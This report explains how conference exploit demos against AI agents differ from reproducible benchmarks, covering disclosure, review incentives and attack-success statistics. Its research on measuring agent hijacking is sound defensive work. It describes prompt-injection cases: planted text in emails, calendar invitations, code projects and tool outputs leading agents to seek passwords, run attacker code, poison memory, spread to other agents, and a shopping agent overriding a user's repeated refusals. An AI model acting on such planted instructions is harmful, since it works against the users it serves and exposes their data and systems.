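# Turning Security-Conference Exploits of AI Agents into Reproducible Safety Evaluations

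## What are agent exploit demos and safety evaluations?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, browse the web, send messages or run code. An exploit demo is a public showing, live or recorded, in which someone makes a named product do something harmful. Security researchers have given such demos since the 1990s on office software, cash machines and cars, and now give them on AI agents. A safety evaluation is a planned test of how an AI system behaves, in which the testers record the conditions and count the results. Machine-learning researchers often build these evaluations as benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests that others can rerun on the same system or a new one.

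Demos and benchmarks of agents often concern the same weakness, which is that text an agent reads while working can change what it does. A demo shows that an attack worked at least once on a product people use, while a benchmark estimates how often a collection of attacks works, usually on a test system researchers built for the purpose. Turning a demo into a benchmark test requires things the demo didn't need, such as a frozen copy of the software and a count of the failed attempts.

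### How text can redirect an agent

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts a likely next token. An application built on a model assembles that text from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and any documents the task requires. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that this is risky because the model processes both instructions and documents as earlier tokens, and nothing inside it enforces a boundary between them.

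Suppose an office worker asks an AI agent to summarise the morning's email. One message is a newsletter whose author has added a footer instructing AI assistants to end any summary with a joke about penguins. The agent's software fetches the messages and adds them to the prompt, along with the developer's instructions and the worker's request. The model might mention the footer, ignore it, or follow it and add a joke the worker didn't ask for. Indirect prompt injection is when an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads, such as an email or web page, as in the last case. The newsletter's author only had to send an email and didn't need access to the worker's computer or account.

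The harm an injection can cause depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can only write summaries can at worst write a bad summary. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns that injection can expose data or trigger unauthorised actions when agents have access to email, files, calendars or business systems. David C says designers should assume the worst an attacker could do with direct control of those tools.

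Security engineers often compare the problem to SQL injection, an older flaw in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the user's input separate from the command so that the database never runs the input. David C argues that language models have no equivalent and may never get one. Developers can scan for suspicious text, train models to prioritise genuine instructions, or mark outside content as data, but these measures reduce the odds of a successful attack without eliminating them. David C therefore puts more weight on conventional safeguards that limit what the agent can do, whatever text it reads.

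If defences only change the odds that an agent is hijacked, it is more useful to ask how often that happens, by which attacks, and with what result than to ask whether it can happen. Security research and its vocabulary developed mostly around the yes-or-no question.

### Exploits, bounties and disclosure

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a security policy, written or unwritten. It defines an exploit as software that uses a vulnerability to make something happen, even if only to prove that the vulnerability exists. For AI agents, the definition of an exploit must be slightly broader, because the "software" can be a paragraph of English in an email. A proof of concept is the smallest working example that shows a flaw is real.

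CERT/CC also distinguishes between a product and an instance of it, which is one particular installation. A flaw in a product may not affect every instance, because it may need a special configuration. This matters for agents because customers connect them to different tools and data. A demo on an agent that can send email does not show what the same attack would do to a customer who has switched that tool off.

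A CVE is an entry with a unique number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Each number refers to one specific vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's *Terminology*. Partner organisations around the world assign the numbers and publish the records, which security staff use to make sure they are discussing the same issue, according to OpenSSF's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)*. Many entries also carry a severity score from 0 to 10, calculated with a standard formula called CVSS. A CVE number does not indicate how often an attack on the vulnerability succeeds.

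A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities in its products. The company decides which products are in scope, and the finder usually has to supply a working exploit to get paid. Google said it paid more than $17 million to 747 researchers through its bug bounties in 2025.

Coordinated disclosure means telling the vendor about a flaw first and publishing after a fix or an agreed delay. Older writing often calls this "responsible disclosure", a term CERT/CC avoids because vendors and researchers disagree about what counts as responsible. CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* notes that the operator of a cloud service can repair a flaw in place, and that such flaws less commonly become public. Many AI agents are hosted products, which the vendor runs on its servers and can change without users installing anything. After such a change, outsiders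 may have no copy of the vulnerable version left to test.

### Black Hat, DEF CON and BSides

Many exploit demos reach the public in Las Vegas in the first week of August, when three security conferences run back to back. The oldest is DEF CON. According to *DEF CON and Black Hat and BSides, Oh My* (2026), it began in 1993, when 18-year-old Jeff Moss planned a farewell party for a friend. The friend left town early, so Moss invited a network of hackers instead, and about 100 people came. Attendance is now above 30,000, and much of the activity takes place in "villages", community-run spaces that each cover a single subject and have their own talks and contests. One of them, the AI Village, covers AI.

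Moss founded Black Hat in 1997 because DEF CON's attendees could not get their employers to pay for the trip. It remains the corporate event of the three. Black Hat (2025) reported 20,000 in-person attendees that August, and Black Hat's *Register Now* (2025) listed an early price of $2,699 for a pass to the Briefings, its main research talks. Black Hat (2026) announced more than 100 peer-reviewed Briefings and more than 120 sponsored sessions for the following year's event. "Presented at Black Hat" can therefore describe either a talk that reviewers selected or a sponsored session, and knowing which helps a reader weigh a demo.

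BSides began in 2009 as a venue for talks that Black Hat had turned down for lack of room. Local organisers run the events under shared guidelines, and Security BSides had counted 960 events in 63 countries by May 2024. Semgrep's *So it's your first time at Hacker Summer Camp* (2026), an attendee's guide on a security company's blog, describes the talks at BSides Las Vegas as generally more introductory than DEF CON's, and the event as easier for newcomers than Black Hat or DEF CON.

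The conferences also differ in what they record for the public. According to Semgrep, DEF CON records and streams its main-stage talks, but many village sessions are not recorded. BSides in Las Vegas hosts a track called Skytalks that forbids recording and photography. A demo shown there may be sound, but people who did not attend cannot examine it.

Barnaby Jack gave one of the best-known demos at Black Hat in 2010. He bought two cash machines of a kind found in bars and petrol stations, put them on stage and made them dispense money without a card or PIN. Another researcher could in principle have bought the same model with the same software and checked the result. Researchers mostly can't do that when the target is an agent on a vendor's servers.

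### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark for agent hijacking has five parts, and the inbox example is enough to show all of them.

The tasks are ordinary jobs, such as summarising messages, finding the date of a meeting or drafting a reply. An agent that refused all work would resist every attack but be useless, so a careful benchmark also records whether the agent still finishes its tasks. The environment is everything around the agent, here an invented mailbox and contacts, plus the tools and settings. Testers who want their results to stay reproducible use a pinned environment, which is a saved copy of the software, settings and dependencies at fixed versions.

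Each attack consists of a planted instruction, a place to put it, and an outcome that counts as success. Static attacks are fixed in advance. In adaptive attacks, the testers revise their attempts against the system under test, which is closer to what a determined attacker would do. A low attack success rate is weaker evidence that a system is safe if the attacks were static, because a defence may stop every attack on an old list and still fail against one written with that defence in mind.

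A verifier is a program outside the agent that checks whether the harmful outcome occurred. In the newsletter example, it would search the finished summary for a penguin joke. For a more serious goal, it might inspect the test mailbox's outgoing messages. The verifier must be outside the agent because the agent's own account can be wrong, and an agent that has followed a planted instruction may never mention it.

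The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack reaches its stated goal under stated conditions. Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks and 4 attacks, and testers run every combination 5 times, for a total of 50 × 4 × 5 = 1,000 attempts. If 120 succeed, the rate is 12%. But each attack accounts for 250 of the attempts, and all 120 successes might come from just one attack. That attack would then work 48% of the time, and the other three would never work. An attacker who knew this would use the one that works, so the average alone can be very misleading.

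### Repeatable and reproducible results

A result is repeatable if the same team can get it again, and reproducible if another team can. Reproducibility is harder to achieve because the other team has only what the first team shares.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) labels papers whose results outsiders have confirmed. Under its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a result counts as "reproduced" when a different team obtains it with the original authors' materials, and as "replicated" when a different team obtains it with materials it developed independently. Until 2020 ACM used the two words the other way round, so older papers need careful reading.

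*Available Badges*, the sysartifacts guidance for research on computer systems, says the original team must provide source code, scripts, input data and the infrastructure needed for the experiments. Reviewers then try to obtain the paper's main results within an allowed tolerance. The tolerance is essential with language models, whose output can vary between runs on identical input. If the first team published a success rate of 12%, a second team that finds 11% or 14% has probably reproduced it, and one that finds 40% has not. ACM's definition likewise calls for a measurement "with stated precision" over multiple trials, which a single success on stage cannot provide.

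A stage demo can be repeatable without being reproducible. The speaker may have run the attack successfully twenty times the night before, yet it may fail when another team tries it on the same hosted product a month later. The vendor may have fixed the flaw, an unrelated update may have changed the model's behaviour, or the second team may have made a mistake. The attack may also have worked only occasionally, and the speaker got lucky. Without a saved copy of the product as it was on the day of the demo, the second team has little hope of telling which explanation is right. Saving such a copy, known as a pinned environment, mostly solves this problem, but the copy becomes outdated as the real product changes.

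### Four forms of evidence

Bounty reports and contest entries fall between conference demos and benchmarks. Contests vary the most because organisers set their own rules. CSET (2024), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described Generative Red Team 2, a contest held at DEF CON that year. The previous year's contest had centred on one-off prompts that drew unwanted responses from several models. In 2024 the organisers chose a single model and asked for flaw reports, which are documented claims, with evidence, that an AI system behaves outside its stated intent and scope. The organisers used the model card, which sets out how the model should behave, as the standard. Entrants had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs, so one bad answer was not enough. A team of judges reviewed every report manually.

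CSET also found that people at the conference used "red-teaming" in two senses. AI developers mostly meant testing a model with hostile prompts, while people from a security background still thought of breaking into networks. An agent is a model connected to other software, so testing one thoroughly requires both skills.

The table gives the usual pattern for each form, and individual cases depart from it.

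| Form of evidence | Who picks the target | How many trials | Who judges success | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage demo | The researcher | Often one on stage, after an unknown number in private | The researcher, in front of an audience | A talk, usually with slides or a recording |
| Bounty report | The researcher, within the vendor's scope | Enough to convince the vendor | The vendor | Often nothing; sometimes an advisory or a CVE |
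| Contest entry | The organisers | As many as the rules require | Judges or an automatic scorer | Whatever the organisers release, from a list of winners to full entries |
| Benchmark | The testers | Many, in a number the testers report | A verifier | Success rates and methods, often with code and tasks |

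## What do security conferences reward?

Researchers who want to demonstrate an AI agent hijack at a security conference must first get their talk accepted. Reviewers usually decide months ahead from a written proposal, so their criteria affect which findings reach the public and what evidence comes with them.

### How a talk gets accepted

Selection starts with a call for papers, a public invitation to propose talks. Black Hat (2026) spent seven weeks that summer taking proposals for its December event in London. Applicants had to describe the problem, their findings and what was new about their approach. Those who had presented any of the work before had to estimate how much of the talk would be new. Anyone who had found a new vulnerability had to say whether they had told the vendor and whether a patch was available. Anyone planning a demo had to explain what the audience would see "that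 proves your findings hold up". Black Hat also wanted a video of an earlier talk so reviewers could judge the applicant's speaking style.

The form had no field for how many times applicants tried the attack or how often it failed. They could put those numbers in the outline, but a proposal was complete without them. A supporting paper was also optional. Black Hat used to give papers more weight. In the *Briefings Call for Papers* (2021) for that year's Las Vegas event, the organisers gave priority to submissions that included a paper, and wrote that the best submissions came with academic-grade papers, proof-of-concept code or video of the work.

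Black Hat's 2021 review board had nearly 70 members, who checked each proposal for uniqueness, expertise and accuracy and often questioned applicants about their bolder claims. Suzy Pallett, Black Hat's president, describes the board as independent of the event's organisers in SiliconANGLE's *How peer review keeps Black Hat's global stage credible* (2026), an interview by one of Black Hat's paid media partners. Pallett said Black Hat received thousands of submissions that year. Straiker's *AI Agents Take Center Stage at Black Hat USA 2026* (2026), a preview by a company that sells AI security, counts 121 Briefings in Las Vegas. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 for the Las Vegas event alone, the board accepted about 6% at most.

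At Black Hat, companies can buy a sponsored session but not a Briefing. In 2021 the conference paid one speaker per team $1,000 plus travel, and allowed the employer's logo on only two slides. But a Briefing can still be good for business, particularly if the speaker's employer sells protection against the flaw being presented. Black Hat therefore asks applicants whether their employer sells anything related to the topic and how they will stay neutral. Some speakers' employers are also Black Hat partners. For example, staff at the security company Zenity have given several Black Hat talks on hijacking agents, and the company was on the conference's list of partners for 2026.

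Smaller conferences can be more open about wanting entertainment. Summercon, a hacker conference in New York, puts every speaker in front of the whole audience, so its organisers look for talks that can keep everyone's attention. Summercon's *CFP Open 2026* (2026) lists seven criteria, starting with "technical" and "novel" but also including "irreverent" and "engages the audience". The organisers also want speakers to describe their dead ends and setbacks, which Black Hat's form doesn't mention. Summercon wants them because audiences enjoy them, but including them also makes a talk better evidence.

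### "POC or GTFO"

Hackers judge claims by the rule "POC or GTFO", short for "proof of concept or get the fuck out". Someone who says a system is insecure should demonstrate it. The rule is useful because almost anyone can imagine a way an agent might go wrong, but a working example shows that the flaw exists.

The rule is also the name of a magazine. Its pseudonymous editor, Pastor Manul Laphroaig, introduced the first issue, *International Journal of PoC || GTFO, Issue 0x00*, in August 2013 (Laphroaig, 2013). In a later invitation to contributors, *A Call for PoC*, Laphroaig asks for one clever technical trick, explained well enough for readers to reproduce it, and adds, "Don't try to make it thorough or broad." A speaker who demonstrates an attack on a hosted product can satisfy an audience without giving them a way to reproduce it.

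DEF CON's organisers defend the rule as a form of science. Since the 2024 conference they have worked with the University of Chicago on an annual report for policymakers, beginning with DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*. In the foreword, Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, traces the community's values to Galileo, Newton and Bacon, and equates "POC or GTFO" with insisting on evidence that others can test. In the introduction, Adam Shostack, a security consultant, writes that hackers empirically test the claim "it's secure". He says the community expects demonstrations, proofs and explanations for its more extraordinary claims, but admits, "We also enjoy a good show, especially while we're in Las Vegas."

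The defence is partly right, because one working exploit refutes a vendor's claim that a product can't be hijacked. But the Almanack's own chapter on AI, titled "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit", includes the complaint that "a collection of great hacks has not resulted in systems being made secure". The editors want developers to define what an AI system should and shouldn't do, and then test it systematically.

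People who defend the rule as empiricism sometimes also choose the talks. In the Shostack + Friends Blog post *Blackhat and Human Factors*, for example, Shostack describes running one of the subject tracks on Black Hat's review board.

But the rule favours flaws that someone can demonstrate in 40 minutes, and the lack of a proof of concept doesn't mean a system is safe. Sometimes a speaker has a proof but can't share it. *Postcards From Las Vegas*, a security researcher's account of the week (Plaskett, 2026), describes a talk at DEF CON in 2026 where two researchers presented an attack on Ubiquiti wireless equipment but withheld the details of the flaws because of a bounty embargo.

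### A count of 2,295 talks

For *Hacker Summer Camp 2026* (August 2026), Semgrep staff classified 2,295 talks from Black Hat, DEF CON and BSides Las Vegas in 2025 and 2026, using the same 27 topics for both years. They also ran text-analysis software on 556 transcripts from 2025, about 3.2 million words in total. Semgrep sells tools that scan code for security flaws, and it sponsored all three events in 2026. Its chief technology officer spoke at Black Hat, and the study recommends pairing AI with a trustworthy verifier, "such as Semgrep".

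The share of talks about AI rose by ten percentage points. Among the AI talks that Semgrep could class as offensive or defensive, offensive talks rose from 23 to 47 and defensive talks fell from 19 to 17. This trend suits Semgrep, which sells defences and suggests that businesses take it as a warning. The trend also fits what review boards ask for, since it is easier to present a new attack as a discovery than a better way of limiting an agent's permissions.

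These numbers are small, though, and cover only part of the field. Semgrep classified talks as offensive or defensive by their vocabulary, and most AI talks apparently fit neither category. In 2025 the two categories together held 42 talks from all three conferences, while DEF CON alone had 105 talks with AI as a main theme. "AI and offence" can also mean using AI to attack something else, so a doubling of that category doesn't mean that agent exploits doubled. Straiker, which also has a commercial interest in the answer, counted 35 of the 121 Briefings at Black Hat in 2026 as relevant to AI security or AI-assisted hacking, and found that most of the offensive AI research targeted agents.

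Semgrep also found that 54% of the programme goes unrecorded. The gap is almost entirely at DEF CON, where about two-thirds of the 2025 programme never became available. BSides filmed 121 of the 124 talks it was allowed to film and released them four months later. Black Hat filmed 101 of 110 Briefings and released them to the public after seven months. The 54% figure doesn't match Semgrep's count of 1,123 talks and 603 videos in 2025, which would leave 46% unrecorded unless some talks had more than one video. Either way, hundreds of talks a year leave behind only an abstract and perhaps some slides.

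That matters because applicants write abstracts to win over a review board, and the conference then prints them to attract an audience. Semgrep found that the average talk in its transcripts was sceptical in tone at all three events, and concluded that speakers are franker on stage than in their abstracts about what didn't work. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Software that scores tone relies heavily on lists of positive and negative words, and a security talk is full of words like "malicious" whatever the speaker thinks of AI. Semgrep also had no transcripts for 2026, so it couldn't check whether the tone had changed.

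### Three talks about hijacked agents

At Black Hat in August 2025, Becca Lynch and Rich Harang, who work on the security of AI systems at the chipmaker NVIDIA, described attacks on several products in *From Prompts to Pwns* (Lynch and Harang, 2025). "Pwn" is slang for taking control of a system. An email made Microsoft Copilot, an office assistant, try to get the user's password. A prompt made PandasAI, an open-source tool that answers questions about data by writing and running code, run an attacker's code on the host computer. Text in a software project made the agent built into Cursor, a code editor, run an attacker's commands on the developer's machine.

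Black Hat published the slides, and the PandasAI flaw has a CVE number. According to SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025), Lynch had reported the Cursor problems to the product's makers, who added optional safeguards but didn't fix the problems. The slides contain no trial counts for any of the attacks, but they do include the useful caution that most "AI" vulnerabilities also need an ordinary software weakness before they cause real damage. A developer could restrict the agent's tools, as both the speakers and David C advise, without knowing any success rates, but the slides would be of little use to someone comparing Cursor with a rival product.

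In *Invitation Is All You Need*, another 2025 Black Hat talk, Ben Nassi and colleagues attacked Google's Gemini assistant through a calendar invitation. Semgrep chose it as one of its favourite talks of the year, describing an indirect prompt injection that led to actions in the physical world. Semgrep gives no trial count, but it notes that Google had already shipped a mitigation and takes this as a sign of how serious the attack was. Readers often have to rely on a vendor's reaction in this way. The mitigation shows that Google thought the problem worth fixing, but Google might have done the same for an attack that worked one time in twenty.

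NVIDIA researchers returned to Black Hat in 2026 with a talk mostly about success rates. Bar Lanyado and Eliya Cohen presented AgentBreaker, an open-source language model that they had trained further to exploit other agents through the tools those agents were connected to. They built 4,500 mock agents for it to attack to produce training data. The model succeeded 66.1% of the time, against 68.2% for Anthropic's Opus 4.5, at about a hundredth of the cost, according to *Notes from Black Hat USA 2026* (2026), an attendee's summary of six Briefings.

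The comparison with Opus 4.5 gives the audience a baseline, which the 2025 slides lacked. The significance of the 2.1-point gap depends on the number of attempts behind each rate. Chance alone would often produce a gap that large with 500 attempts per model, but rarely with 5,000. Mock agents make such counts practical because no vendor can block the researchers' account or change the target partway through. Plaskett, who was also in the audience, called the talk "real AI/ML data science" and linked to its slides. For another Briefing, on finding flaws in the software of connected devices, Plaskett also linked to the speaker's code. Black Hat welcomes code releases but evidently doesn't require them.

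### The argument over stunt hacking

Security professionals were complaining about showmanship long before anyone hijacked an AI agent. In September 2014 Dave Aitel, who ran the security firm Immunity, posted *Junk Hacking Must Stop!* to a security mailing list. Aitel was tired of talks about breaking into household gadgets that everyone already knew were insecure, and also complained about Barnaby Jack's cash machine hacks. Aitel wrote that someone who owned the same gadget could probably repeat the hack, "but maybe not, because testing is hard". Bailey (2014) mostly agreed in a reply on the same list, and added that hackers who mocked the engineers behind these devices often didn't understand the risks the devices faced. Bailey wanted more attention to tangible risks and affordable security measures.

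Such showpieces became known as "stunt hacking", a term the security blog Carnal0wnage (2015) credits to Aitel. The blog attributes the practice to incentives. A dramatic hack of a car or aeroplane alarms a public that knows little about the technology. The researcher's employer hopes the coverage will bring in customers, and the researcher hopes for job offers, a raise and more invitations to speak. The security firm Anitian went further in *Enough with the Stunt Hacking*, calling one researcher's aeroplane hacks "self-promotion of the worst kind". Anitian proposed judging researchers' motives by where they publish, with tweets and commercial magazines counting against them. That is a poor test, because where a researcher announces an attack has no bearing on whether it works.

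Security professionals also mock the hype in their own field. The Pwnie Awards, which they have given out since 2007, long included a prize for the most over-hyped bug. The 2016 winner was Badlock, a flaw in file-sharing software. The organisers complained in *The 2016 Pwnie Winner For Most Over-Hyped Bug* (Pwnie Awards, 2016) that it had received a countdown timer, a logo and a website "all for a Denial of Service bug", meaning one that can knock a service offline. But a bug could be serious and still win. Pwnie Awards' *Pwine Award Winners*, which runs to 2023, lists Shellshock as the 2015 winner, though attackers were exploiting that bug within days of its disclosure. In 2019 the organisers added an award for the most under-hyped research, and no over-hyped winner appears on the list after that year.

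Others on Aitel's mailing list defended the drama. Marc Maiffret, who had worked with Jack, argued that old and simple flaws in everyday devices should shock people because manufacturers had made so little progress. If researchers found a way to attack cars remotely, Maiffret wanted the demonstration to be as dramatic as possible so that carmakers would fix the problem. Remes (2014) replied in agreement and added that junk hacking could help find problems that many products share. If researchers can extract the encryption keys from 20 random devices in the same way, the whole industry has a problem to fix. But Remes also blamed the community for judging research by the number and fame of the conferences that had accepted it.

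Maiffret soon got the demonstration when, in 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely disabled a Jeep on a highway with a journalist at the wheel. Within days, its manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The hack won the 2016 Pwnie Award for best junk or stunt hack. It is probably the strongest single example in favor of spectacle, because the recall was large and came soon after the publicity.

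The argument for publicity is older still. The hacker Weld Pond made it in reply to a talk by Marcus Ranum on the harms of publishing flaws in full. Weld Pond had no doubt that some flaws would have gone unfixed for many months if their discoverers hadn't been about to publish. Researchers who never intended to go public had told Weld Pond that vendors treated them very differently. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, makes a similar case for today's conferences in *Security Conferences Keep Us Honest* (2023). He says researchers face large companies that control the whole disclosure process and would often rather avoid bad publicity than fix the problem. In his view, a conference talk gives the researcher "a tiny stick" to poke them with.

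These accounts are believable, but they come from people who give such talks, and people remember the stunts that worked. Nobody in the exchange counted the stunts that fixed nothing, or the flaws that vendors repaired after a private email. Michal Zalewski, another well-known researcher, took a middle position that has aged well. In *Junk Hacking Must Stop!*, Zalewski (2014) conceded that much of the headline-grabbing work was poorly thought out, and that journalists and ticket sales would keep rewarding it, but warned against dismissing a whole field because its most visible research was bad, as many people had done with web security a decade earlier.

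The same caution applies to talks about agents. SC Media's reporter called Bargury "a great showman and natural comedian" after Zenity's 2025 Black Hat talk, in which the team got a customer-service agent to email out customer records. Microsoft had paid a bounty for that flaw, so the jokes are no reason to doubt the finding.

### What machine-learning venues want instead

A machine-learning paper on agent hijacking usually centres on a table of attack success rates for several models or defences. Reviewers expect a comparison with baselines, the best earlier methods run under the same conditions. They may also ask for tests that remove one part of a method at a time, to find out which parts contribute to the result. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist covering topics such as limitations, statistical significance and access to code and data.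 Authors can answer "no", but they should explain why.

The checklist covers much of what is missing from Black Hat's form. It has no item on whether the attack works on a product that people use, or whether the vendor knows about it. Researchers who need to compare their numbers with earlier ones have good reason to use the same test systems as everyone else, and a paper can do well without testing a commercial agent.

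Academic security conferences sit somewhere between the two. For its 2025 Security Symposium, USENIX, an association for computing researchers, began requiring authors to make their research results publicly available or explain why they can't. The contents list of its 2026 call includes a separate section on submitting machine-learning work. Academics also like showmanship, and *WOOT '25 Call for Lightning Talks, Demos, and Posters*, for a USENIX workshop on attack research, invited people to bring a live demo that would make everyone who saw it "say woot".

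DEF CON has also started borrowing from research conferences. In August 2026 its AI Village held its first poster session, in which authors stand beside a summary of their work and answer questions. It accepted 34 projects. One, by Utku Yildirim and Ozgun Kultekin, tested whether an injection could spread from one agent to another through a shared channel such as a chat workspace. They counted a success only if the second agent took an unintended action with its own tools; merely reading the planted text didn't count. By that standard the injection spread in 21 of 26 tests, according to the abstract in AI Village's *Poster Archive* (2026). Another abstract in the archive describes five attacks on shopping agents, including one in which the agent overrode a user who had refused seven times, but includes no attempt counts for any of the five.

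## How much does one successful demo prove?

The AI Village abstract on shopping agents shows that an agent can override a user's refusal, even without attempt counts, because one genuine success is enough to prove that this can happen. Showing how often it happens, such as in 5% of attempts, also requires a count of the failures.

One successful demo can refute a vendor's claim that its agent can't be hijacked, but it does little to tell today's agents apart. The testing company Gray Swan ran a public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack 13 models with planted text. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, counted about 272,000 attempts and 8,648 successes, with at least one success against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a seventeenfold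 difference that one successful demo against each would not have revealed. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, helped with the analysis and reported both findings in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* (2026).

### What the presenter chooses

Even an honest presenter decides what the audience sees, and several of those decisions can make an attack look more dependable than it is.

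A presenter who records 20 attempts can show only the one that worked. Entrants in DEF CON's 2024 flaw-report contest couldn't do this because the organisers logged every prompt and output, according to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024). An attack picked because it worked once will also tend to do worse the next time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of the successful attacks from the competition they studied, many failed on the model they had originally beaten, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models.

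Some security researchers publish their failures. Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* describes an attack that got false information into Claude's long-term memory in 5 of 10 runs. In all ten, the model flagged a possible injection or questioned whether it should store the information. A video of a single run could have made the attack look reliable or useless.

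The presenter also chooses the model version, and the name on the screen may not show which model was running. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a document reporting the developer's tests of the new model, includes an example. When a safety filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1, Anthropic's software can pass the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. In one set of coding attacks, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response. About 10% of the attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded, and none succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so anyone who hijacked "Fable 5.1" in that test had hijacked Opus 4.8. (The filter may have diverted the more dangerous attacks, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to Opus 4.8.) A demo of such an attack would show a real risk to customers but little about the newer model.

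The result also depends on the setup, including the agent's tools and permissions and where it encounters the planted text. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, VentureBeat reported. The position of the planted text can matter as much. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), researchers planted an instruction in the output of different tools and ran 20 trials for each position. The attack worked 12 times when the text came from the first tool the agent called, twice when it came from the third, and never when it came from the fourth or fifth. The agent may often have finished its task before making a fourth call. A presenter can put the text wherever the attack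 works best.

If an attack needs the user to click something, the presenter does it during the demo. Suppose one user in five would approve the action, and the attack works 40% of the time after approval. Customers then face a success rate of 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%, but on stage it looks like 40% or higher.

Finally, the audience sees the product that failed and seldom hears about the ones that resisted the attack. If a researcher tries an attack once on each of ten products, and it has a 5% chance of working on each, the chance that at least one product will fail is about 40%. A successful demo against a resistant product is also much stronger evidence that other products are vulnerable than a demo against a weak one. In the competition, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time against each of the other models, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the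 weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5.

### What one success in 20 attempts allows

Suppose the presenter reports that one of 20 attempts succeeded. The observed rate is 5%, but very different true rates could easily have produced the same result. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success, the exact interval comes from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of successes.

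The lower end of the interval is the success rate at which one or more successes in 20 tries would happen only 2.5% of the time. Solving 1 − (1 − p)^20 = 0.025 gives p of about 0.1%. The upper end, about 25%, is the rate at which one success or none would happen only 2.5% of the time. The presenter's result is therefore consistent with an attack that works anywhere from about once in 800 tries to once in four. If the presenter tried only once and succeeded, the interval runs from 2.5% to 100%. The interval can't be calculated without knowing how many times the presenter tried.

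By the same formula, if an attack's true success rate is 5%, the chance that all 20 attempts fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one success is about 64%. A presenter who tries the attack 20 times in an evening of rehearsal will probably get a convincing video of it working.

A run of failures is weak evidence too. If the true success rate is 5%, 60 attempts in a row will all fail 4.6% of the time, so 60 straight failures only just rule out a 5% rate with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, n failures with no successes are consistent with a rate of up to about 3/n. The paper on injection depth uses a slightly different method and reports its intervals. For no successes in 20 attempts, the interval reaches 16.1%, and for 2 in 20 it runs from 2.8% to 30.1%. These intervals overlap too much to show whether the attack worked better from the third tool than from the fourth.

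Repeating an attack ten times gives a better estimate of its success rate than trying it once, but the estimate is still imprecise. Embrace The Red's 5 successes in 10 attempts are consistent with any true rate from 19% to 81%, so they are too few to show whether the attack met a threshold such as the 50% reproducibility that OpenAI asks for in some bounty reports.

### The attacker can try again

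Security researchers reasonably reply that attackers cherry-pick too. An attacker can try several products, look for users who have granted the widest permissions, and keep only the attempt that works. The defender has to stop every attempt, because a single success may be enough to copy a mailbox or permanently destroy files. On this view, the best run out of 20 is the relevant one, because it is the run the victim will experience.

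A low success rate is even less reassuring when an attacker can reach many people at once. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without targeting anyone in particular. If each agent independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of following the email's malicious instruction, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

A low rate may also mean only that the testers didn't try very hard. CAISI showed this in January 2025 in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a report on tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark from ETH Zurich that places agents in simulated workplaces, banks and travel services. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks specifically for that model, and the best one worked 81% of the time. They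 developed the attacks on one set of user tasks and measured success on another, so the 81% didn't just come from picking the cases that had gone well.

CAISI also measured the effect of retrying. It tested attacks with five goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files and demanding a ransom, and ran each attack 25 times. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% when an attack counted as successful if any of its 25 attempts worked.

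Developers have since published similar figures for newer models. The table compares them with what 1 − (1 − p)^n would give if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. The tests differ, so the rows shouldn't be used to rank the models.

| Model and test | One attempt | Many attempts | Formula predicts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five AgentDojo goals | 57% | 80% after 25 | Over 99.9% | CAISI |
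| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% | The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 2.7% | 68% after 200 | 99.6% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | About 6% | Anthropic |
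| Claude Fable 5.1, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 | About 1.5% | Anthropic |

The security researchers are right that retries matter. In several of these tests, a rate that looked tolerable for one attempt became alarming after a hundred or more. But the formula overestimates the rate in every row, and badly when there are many attempts.

### Why the formula overshoots

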